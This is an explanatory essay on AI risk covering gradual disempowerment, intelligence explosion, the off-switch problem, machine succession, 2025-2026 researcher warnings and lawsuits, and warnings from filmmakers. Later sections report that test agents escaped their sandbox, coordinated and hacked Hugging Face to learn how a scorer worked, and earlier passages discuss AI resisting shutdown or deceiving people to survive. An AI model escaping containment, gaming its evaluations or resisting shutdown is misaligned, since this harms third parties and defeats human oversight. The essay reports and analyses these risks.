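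Countries that live on oil revenue are the closest existing parallel. *Position* (2026), which urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state spends heavily on its citizens but gives them little say in government. The oil states are therefore decent evidence that a government that doesn't need its people's taxes can deny them a voice, but poor evidence that it will let them starve. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can last.

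*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that using one of these three systems to repair another often just moves the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the state for their living just as the state depends less on them. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read and believe. Companies can also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising, which wins them favorable laws and public support, and so larger profits.

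The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of economic and political influence keeps shrinking. This has been compared to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure food, housing or basic freedoms because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, even though the economy as a whole is enormously rich.

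Going from relative to absolute displacement would take much more than inattention. Governments would have to let people go hungry amid great wealth, which even undemocratic oil states mostly avoid. The loss would also have to be irreversible, a condition that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets too.

### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that somebody has to receive the income. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, governments can tax them. Rich owners would remain the main customers for culture and would favor ideas that served them. Davidson agrees that most people might lose influence, but he thinks it would pass to a few executives, officials and investors. He can't see why the heads of the American and Chinese governments and of a few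 AI companies, advised by truthful AI, would compete so fiercely that they all lost control. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though AI does what its developers intend.

Some history supports the other side. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to a new class of entrepreneurs. David Duvenaud, a co-author, asked in a podcast interview how kings who once owned everything ended up as figureheads. Ownership is a legal claim that the owner needs someone to enforce. But kings noticed they were losing power. The English Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded. Aristocrats also lost power to other people, which is closer to what Davidson expects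 than to a world in which no human is in charge.

Davidson adds that a slow problem leaves time to respond, with the help of better AI. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit lists this answer among the ways researchers put the subject aside. Waiting makes sense if people will still have the power to act on good advice when they get it, but according to the paper, they would be losing that power.

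In his sociological critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the scenario includes plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, as if people would not organize against their own displacement. The Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, English farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects workers and investors who make their living from AI to form one political bloc and people who have lost jobs or autonomy to form another. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI so differently.

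He calls a decisive backlash a "social singularity", which occurs when the expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives, in which case predicting machine rule might prevent it.

Jedlička makes a good case that people would fight back, but says much less about whether they would win. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had short-lived effects and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. But the soldiers of 1812 were people, who might have refused to march. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right about automated security forces, resistance has its best chance while armies and employers still need people.

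*Memetic Capture* (2026), which appeared two months before the critique, offers a possible answer to it. Citizens can notice that they have lost a job or a vote. But culture shapes what people want, so a cultural shift would feel to them like a change of mind, and they might never experience the loss that would make them resist. This may be true, but it is hard to test because both contentment and complaint would fit the theory. It also covers only culture. *Memetic Capture* accepts that people can in principle recognize economic and political losses, so those who lose their jobs could still resist.

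Researchers have begun to look for smaller signs in the way people use chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, examines whether relying on an AI distorts a person's picture of reality or leads to judgments that aren't really their own. It doesn't count deference as harmful in itself, since a patient can take sound medical advice from an AI without losing anything. The study treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural condition, so findings about individual users can't show that a whole society has reached it.

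### The intelligence explosion

Hawking's account of machines that improve themselves goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

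The argument shows that a better machine is possible, but not how much better it would be or how long it would take to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, treats this as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence. If an AI speeds up AI research by 20% and each gain makes possible another half as large, the next gains are 10% and 5%, and the total levels off at about 40%. If each gain instead makes possible a slightly larger one, progress accelerates until something else stops it. The outcome depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the researchers get better at finding them.

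In Restrepo's second model, AI does science, and ideas become harder to find as technology advances, at a rate he calls β. Output then grows at g × (1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of compute. If compute grew by 30% a year and β were 1, the economy would grow by 60% a year, which is very fast but steady. He concludes that an explosion would need "an exploding amount of compute".

But he assumes that the growth of compute comes from outside the model. If companies spent a fixed share of output on new computers at a constant price, more output would buy more compute, which would produce still more output, and the same equations would give an explosion. It would last until chip factories, electricity or materials ran short. So the model doesn't rule out Good's scenario, but the scenario would depend on the physical supply of computers.

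AI researchers raise the related objection that research needs experiments as well as ideas. Suppose half of a project's time goes into writing code and half into waiting for test runs. An AI that codes ten times faster would shorten the project by only 45%, and one that codes instantly would only halve it. An AI that is good enough at research might get around some of this by choosing more informative experiments or running them on smaller models. Data is another limit. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder for business strategy or the effects of a new drug on patients.

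As of late 2026, part of Good's loop exists. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, including work on its own successors. This was speculation in 1965, when Good thought that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain. That turned out to be largely unnecessary. But writing code is only one part of AI research, so a laboratory can automate most of its coding without doubling its rate of discovery. The evidence supports a feedback loop but doesn't yet show whether its gains are growing or fading.

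### Why a machine might avoid being stopped

An extremely capable machine would be no threat to human control if it always let people switch it off. But it might resist, even without malice. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would have reason to acquire resources and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off.

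Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. A machine that maximizes its score will therefore disable the switch, whether its goal is coffee, profit or a cure for cancer. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result, that in many simple environments most possible goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open. Their theorem concerns perfect maximizers with goals drawn from a wide range, but real AI systems are far from perfect maximizers, and their developers don't pick goals at random.

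Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, rejects this whole account. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution built those drives into a social species, and that machines, which did not evolve that way, will lack them unless someone puts them in. This is a good answer to the fear, common in films, that robots will resent people. But it does not address Russell's robot, which has no drive to survive and disables its off switch only because it can't fetch the coffee if it is turned off.

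LeCun's better reply is that no sensible engineer would build the coffee robot. Designers would add a penalty for interfering with people, test the machine and fix what went wrong, as they did with cars and aircraft. In the example, any penalty above 0.1 would be enough. But nobody writes a current AI system's goals as a formula. Developers train the system on examples and feedback, then try to work out from its behavior what it has learned. A machine that leaves the switch alone in tests may have learned to do so always, or only when someone is watching.

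The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's computers during a security test in July 2026 seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored. That fits Russell's account of obstacles and goals better than the idea that machines have a will to live. But to escape human control for good, such agents would need money, computers and electricity that their owners couldn't cut off, and they would have to keep these while governments and rival companies tried to shut the agents down.

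This last stage is the hardest to defend. Machines still can't maintain or reproduce themselves, so a system that destroyed the people who maintain it would soon fail too. But it might not need to destroy anyone if it could keep itself running by paying, persuading or deceiving people. The economic route also makes a takeover easier. If robots already repaired the power stations and AI already managed the companies, a misaligned system would have much less to seize, and people would have fewer ways to stop it.

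### Choosing machine heirs

Some people think humanity should willingly give way to machines. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", Richard Sutton took up Moravec's idea of machine descendants and said we should prepare for succession rather than resist it. He argued that succession is inevitable, but that would not make it desirable, so its supporters need further reasons.

One argument for accepting replacement is that machines would be our descendants. Parents don't expect their children to share all their values or obey them forever, and many are glad when their children surpass them. The economist Robin Hanson adds that our biological descendants will probably have values we would find alien too, so it is inconsistent to dread only the artificial ones. Another argument is that biology has no special moral importance. Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as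 fast as possible, declares in a founding text that it has no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. On this view, if machines could have richer experiences and understand more than we do, it might be better for them to fill the universe than for us to.

The second argument assumes that the machines would have experiences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom *Gradual Disempowerment* cites, uses the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a future with advanced technology in which nobody is conscious. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, so a handover might leave no one to benefit from it. The comparison with children may also fail, because nothing guarantees that machine heirs would grow up among people, love some of them and take over only as the older generation ages, as children usually do.

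Some people believe it would be fine for AI to replace humanity. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit suggests that this belief spreads because it is comforting. People who build AI and fear that it may replace humanity can resolve the tension by adopting it. This may well explain some of the belief's popularity among engineers, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

Davidson sketches one way a belief held by so few people could lead to an actual handover. In this scenario, companies that give their AI more freedom make more money, and their owners come to prefer moral views that justify what they are doing. The owners start to say that AI systems deserve rights and should be allowed to spend resources on their own goals. People who object use AI less and fall behind. People would first use succession as an excuse and later adopt it as policy. That would require many people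 to accept that their own children should inherit less, and no government has adopted anything like it.

Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that really is on our side, since people are often selfish and incompetent. But he means AI that would govern for the benefit of humans, as a good doctor decides on a patient's treatment, whereas Sutton's successors would hold power in their own right.

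That makes consent the central problem. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, but he also holds that nobody speaks for humanity. If so, nobody can agree to succession on its behalf. The companies able to build the successors would make the decision, and everyone else would find out afterward.

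## What are scientists warning about, and what do they want done?

Many of the people who could build machine successors to humanity think it would be reckless to try, at least for now. Since 2023, AI researchers have signed several open letters, and some have quit their companies and publicly criticized them. Most are worried about losing control of AI rather than about jobs, and they agree much more about the danger than about what to do.

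### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Max Tegmark, published a letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If the laboratories refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) counted over 1,000 experts among the signers, including Yoshua Bengio. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of computer science's highest honors, for work on neural networks. Silicon Valley ignored the request, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company that year.

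Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, according to Fortune (2026). He had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement drew wide support partly because it committed signers to so little that people who wanted a ban and people who wanted only more research funding could both sign it.

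### The 2025 call for a prohibition

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a more definite demand, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Prince Harry also signed.

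Unlike the six-month pause, the prohibition would leave existing AI alone and last until its conditions were met, with no set end date. It would also reverse the burden of proof. A company can now build whatever it likes unless somebody shows that the result would be dangerous, but under the prohibition it would first have to convince scientists and the public that the result would be safe.

The conditions are vague, though. The signers didn't say how much agreement counts as a consensus or how to measure public support. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because developers can't be sure how capable a system will be until they have trained it. A workable ban would have to apply to something inspectors can check beforehand, such as the amount of computing power used in training, and any such limit would block some harmless systems and allow some dangerous ones.

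### Warnings from inside the companies

In 2026, more of the warnings came from AI companies and their employees. In June, Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported. On July 28, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They feared that companies were close to fully automating AI research, and that capabilities would then improve too fast for anyone to oversee.

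According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, they accepted that a company or country that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a deliberate pace. This was a request for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown. The most important missing tool is verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping to an agreement. That summer, more than 200 participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates also called for work toward a coordinated slowdown and for a ban on AI in nuclear decisions.

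The letter appeared less than two weeks after Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced the break-in that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three organizations during tests.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because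 they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He also judged today's models to be low risk, which many people who repeated the 10% figure left out.

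A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year if spread evenly, though Hubinger presumably thinks most of it comes later, with more capable systems. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgment, not the output of a model or a count of past cases. The outcome it describes, "kill all humans", is less ambiguous than the phrases in most surveys.

Coxon's post had 159 million views within days. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which statements from company heads soon increased. Jan Leike had written a very similar post when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and it drew 6.1 million views. The difference mostly reflects how worried the public had become. Some of that worry had good grounds, because a company had since reported that its models had escaped from a test and attacked strangers, which no company had reported in 2024.

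### The executives' slowdown and two opposite lawsuits

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reports that he wanted capabilities to grow more slowly so that safety work could keep up, with independent auditors checking the companies and international cooperation on rules. He did not call for a halt, and wrote that "Progress will still seem fast". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, agreed the same day that the pace should be slower.

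This was a change for Amodei, who had called in an earlier essay for transparency laws first and binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that that approach was far too slow for someone who thought "powerful AI" was one or two years away. California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light transparency law.

Six days after the September essay, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026) describes their case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are cheating their customers, much as rivals who agree on prices are. They object to a private agreement among competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation.

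Under antitrust law, the plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives can publicly hold the same opinion without having made one. But arguing publicly for coordination carries a legal risk. The employees wrote about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" to explain why coordination was necessary, and the plaintiffs quote their statement as evidence that it was under way. Amodei had foreseen this risk and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, said that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law.

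Employees who fear that AI could kill everyone have to choose between leaving, as Coxon did, and staying, as Hubinger has. The better choice depends on what they achieve by staying. Hubinger can test Anthropic's models before anyone else sees them, and if people like him left, less cautious people might replace them. But their presence also reassures customers and regulators, and their work helps the company go faster. In the interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, with Rob Wiblin, Bengio calls it absurd to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors. He proposes instead to build an honest predictor called "Scientist AI". Critics reply that frontier AI is advancing so fast that his design may arrive too late to matter.

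Within two months of being sued for agreeing to slow down, the same companies were sued for failing to stop. Claims Journal, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued five AI developers in San Francisco on November 12 to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the executives' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

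Anthropic's critics made a similar charge on November 18, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. More than a thousand people have signed, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, signed it, and so did Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism. Because the signers disagree about the danger, their signatures are evidence about Anthropic's reputation but not about how likely extinction is.

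### How the demands differ

| Proposal | What it asks for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of March 2023 | A pause of at least six months | AI companies, or governments if they refused |
| Statement of May 2023 | That extinction risk be a global priority | Nobody in particular |
| Statement of October 2025 | A prohibition, with two conditions for lifting it | Not specified, but only governments could enforce it |
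| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for an international slowdown | The US government, with other countries |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause in advanced AI, and international agreements | Congress, then other governments |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower progress, independent audits and global rules | AI companies and governments |
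| Nonprofits' suit, November 2026 | A halt to the most advanced models of five developers | A California court |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill in the table a few days before Coxon resigned. Newton thought it was unclear whether the bill would become law.

Some of these proposals conflict. If companies are allowed to continue more slowly under audit, as Amodei wants, they may eventually build superintelligence without the consensus that the 2025 signers require. A court order against five American developers would not bind anyone in China. But most of the other proposals could be stages of one plan: governments first develop ways to check one another, then agree on a slower pace, and prohibit superintelligence until they know how to control it.

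### The objections

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects AI*, thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion ignores human bottlenecks in building models. AI is superhuman in some mathematics and programming but still weak in intuition and creativity, so Lambert expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps with research but gives smaller returns than the laboratories hope.

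The usual reply is that nobody can wait for proof of extinction, because no one would be left to learn from it. That is true, but the same argument would justify a warning about any catastrophe somebody could imagine. People who warn of extinction therefore need evidence about the earlier steps, and by late 2026 they had some. Models had broken out of test environments and attacked real companies without instructions to do so. These incidents are good evidence that developers can't reliably contain their systems, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because the damage was limited and people could still stop the systems. Lambert himself thinks AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and biological disasters deserve serious debate, and that these risks alone might make a slowdown worthwhile.

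The Trump administration's main concern is China. It wants American laboratories to stay ahead, and Trump has described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". If the United States slowed down and China didn't, Chinese developers could take the lead and would have no obvious reason to be more careful. This is a strong objection to a slowdown by one country, and *Pacing the Frontier* accepts it. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that each side could verify. The two governments began a dialogue on AI in September, according to a headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, but a dialogue is a long way from inspections. Verification would also be hard. Satellites can spot a huge data center but can't show what it is computing, and a better training method can spread on a memory stick.

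Other critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. The warnings didn't deter investors. Anthropic's value rose from $965 billion when Coxon resigned to $1.5 trillion when it sold its shares in November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has made a related argument, that it is dangerous to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. He has an interest too, since Meta is trying to catch up with the companies that such regulation might favor.

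The advertising theory explains company statements better than resignations. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares became his to keep, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Hinton gave up a senior post at Google. Leike is a less clear case, because he left OpenAI for Anthropic. Hubinger still works at Anthropic and may well profit from its success, but in a 2022 talk, before the company had a product to advertise, he already guessed that a powerful AI might murder people once it thought it could. Trump's own complaint also fits badly with the theory. He asked why executives would want regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and if he is right about the effect, their warnings work against their companies' commercial interests.

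People who give up money for a belief are probably sincere, which counters the accusation that they are advertising. But sincere people are often wrong, so the sacrifice doesn't show that the belief is true.

The last common objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors raised this objection within days of the March 2023 letter, pointing to exploited workers, data used without permission and power concentrated in a few companies. Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is a false one. He is clearly right about some policies. Independent auditors could check a hiring system for racial bias and also look for signs that a model deceives its testers. But a prohibition on superintelligence would not help an illustrator whose pictures a company has already used for training.

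Warnings about extinction do not seem to have crowded out other concerns in 2026. On July 18, Americans held 142 protests against data centers, mostly over electricity bills, noise, pollution and water. New York's governor ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centers. An open letter that July called for action on economic disruption, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* covered it. These concerns might still have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

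### What builders of AI know

People who build AI have an advantage in this debate because they see models months before the public does and know which safety methods have failed. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence is more informative than his 10% estimate. It concerns his own job, so he would know if there were a plan, and it doesn't flatter his employer.

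An extinction estimate combines several judgments, and expertise in AI helps with only some of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that its goals would conflict with ours, and a 50% chance that people would then fail to stop it from killing everyone. Multiplying these gives 10%. (The figures are an illustration, not Hubinger's.) People who train models know more than most of us about the first figure and much more about the second. The third depends on governments, armies and power companies, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of those. Someone who accepted the first two figures but put the third at 5% would get 1%.

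The same is true of jobs. An engineer can judge whether a model drafts a good contract, but whether law firms then hire fewer lawyers depends on liability, clients and how much more legal work people would buy if it were cheaper. Economists and labor lawyers know more about those questions. Hinton was right about neural networks when most of his field was wrong, but he misjudged how soon AI would make radiologists unnecessary.

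Researchers who correctly predict what AI will learn to do can still be wrong about when. Lambert concedes that researchers at the leading laboratories "have been right again and again" about AI's capabilities, and that they predicted them better than he did. He argues that this doesn't make their next forecast right, especially when they spend their days among colleagues who share their beliefs. Norbert Wiener and Bill Joy were also distinguished insiders, and their warnings have held up better than Joy's timetable.

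On September 12, Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. He is very well placed to judge how capable such agents will be by March 2027. Whether they take over anything will also depend on how quickly banks, hospitals and network operators repair their software, which he can't see from inside Anthropic.

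## How much should a filmmaker's warning count?

People who build AI know their own models well but know less about armies and power grids. Film directors have no professional knowledge of any of these, yet millions of people first encountered the idea of machines turning on humanity in their films. James Cameron, who wrote and directed *The Terminator* (1984), and Ridley Scott, who directed *Blade Runner* (1982), have both warned about AI in recent interviews. Cameron worries mainly about weapons and Scott about electricity.

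In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends killer robots back in time. The story is so familiar that July 22 became known as "Skynet Day" when news broke in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

### Cameron's argument about weapons

In August 2025 Cameron told *Rolling Stone* that there was "still a danger of a Terminator-style apocalypse" if people joined AI to weapons, including nuclear ones. He argued that events in a modern war move so fast that only a superintelligence could process them in time, according to GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"*. He added that perhaps "we'll be smart and keep a human in the loop", but that people are fallible too, and their mistakes have nearly caused nuclear wars before.

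James Cameron told the Canadian broadcaster CTV in 2023 that weaponized AI would leave "no ability to de-escalate" (Kellman and Bahr, 2026, *James Cameron tried to warn us*). At a robotics summit in 2026, he explained why armies might take the risk anyway. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), which hosted the summit, he said that a country would attach AGI to a weapon about ten minutes after an adversary did.

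Together these remarks make a reasonable argument. As each side's weapons get faster, the other side has less time to respond, so a commander who waits for human approval may lose. Armies therefore hand more and more decisions to machines, until a false alarm can start a war before the two sides have talked. This is much more plausible than the film because it doesn't depend on machines hating people or even being conscious.

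A Cold War incident supports the part of the warning about time. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He was right, but he needed a few minutes to question the computer's report.

The weakest step is the claim that only a superintelligence could keep up. A country with missile submarines at sea doesn't have to answer a nuclear attack within minutes, because the submarines would survive and could strike back the next day. Speed matters more when shooting down incoming missiles, and navies handed that decision to machines decades ago. The American Phalanx gun, for example, can find and fire at a missile without waiting for a sailor. Governments have so far been warier about nuclear weapons. In November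 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them, though the agreement doesn't provide for inspections or stop either country from using AI to advise the people who decide.

Advice can be nearly as powerful as a decision if nobody has time to question it. Kellman and Bahr describe Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says analysts examine the proposed targets independently. But intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each one. If that is true, humans were in the loop but had no chance to question the machine the way Petrov did.

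The American general Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had raised a similar problem in 2016. He used the film's name in the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" to describe a problem of law and timing: machines may be able to make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules.

### A prophet with doubts

Cameron sometimes takes credit for having seen this coming. Mediaite's *James Cameron Believes AI Can Spark a ‘Nuclear Arms Race’* quotes him as saying "I warned you guys in 1984". His own account of the origin of *The Terminator* makes it sound much less like a forecast. In BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, he recalls being ill with a fever in a cheap hotel in Rome in 1981 and dreaming of a chrome skeleton emerging from a fire. He modeled the robot partly on the relentless killers of slasher films. The plot grew out of a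 fear of nuclear war, which he then thought "very possible, even likely, given enough time".

James Cameron has lately sounded less sure that he can predict the future. The Express Tribune's *Yesterday's fantasy, today's reality* (2025) reports that he was struggling to write a new *Terminator* story because he didn't know what to say "that won't be overtaken by real events". He also told *Rolling Stone* that superintelligence might be the answer to climate change and nuclear weapons, though he wasn't predicting that it would be.

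Cameron isn't against AI in general either. The A.V. Club notes that he joined the board of Stability AI, known for its image generator, and has been learning to use such tools in his own films. But according to CBS News, he finds it "horrifying" to create a character and a performance without an actor. These positions are consistent, since someone can want AI in a visual-effects studio and not in a missile bunker. The board seat gives him a reason to speak well of image generators but no obvious reason to warn about weapons. It also doesn't teach him anything about how nuclear forces work.

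### Scott and the off switch

Scott made his latest warning in August 2026, in an interview with the founders of the Starmus science festival. He said an AI could "tap into every electrical system", and whoever did that could control the world or switch everything off. Loving (2026) points out in *Ridley Scott Warns We ‘Can’t Trust’ AI Leaders to Protect the World* that Scott had spoken of the need to "embrace AI" in film around the release of *Gladiator II*. But he was already worried in 2023. TechSpot's *Blade Runner director Ridley Scott calls AI a "technical hydrogen bomb"* quotes a very similar warning from that year, in which AI shuts down the world's electricity and money.

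Attacks on power grids are possible. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by working the switches by hand. In April 2025 a failure unrelated to hacking blacked out most of Spain and Portugal within seconds, but most people had power again by the next morning. A capable AI could perhaps cause something worse and keep engineers from repairing it. But no single system controls the world's electricity, and even North America has several largely separate grids. An AI that switched off every grid would also lose power to its own data centers once their backup generators ran out of fuel. Long regional blackouts, or the threat of them, are a more realistic danger than an AI taking control of the world.

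Scott's distrust of AI executives is a separate matter, because it is a judgment about people. Many viewers may share it, but Coxon and others who have worked for those executives are much better placed to judge them.

### The July break-in compared with Skynet

The break-in began while OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with their safeguards reduced to see what they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.

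METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, got into dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, six days after the last serious attack on Hugging Face.

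Skynet attacks people because it regards them as a threat to its existence, whereas the agents were trying to pass a test. They had already worked out the answers, but they expected an automated scorer to disqualify them for cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Both could be right, since hundreds of agents took part and some kept going long after they had the answers. The attack gained them nothing, because the scorer OpenAI was using didn't check how they had found the answers.

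The agents showed little interest in protecting themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances or end their runs, because the results would help the others. Skynet would not have done that, and neither would Stuart Russell's coffee robot, which guards its off switch so that it can finish its task.

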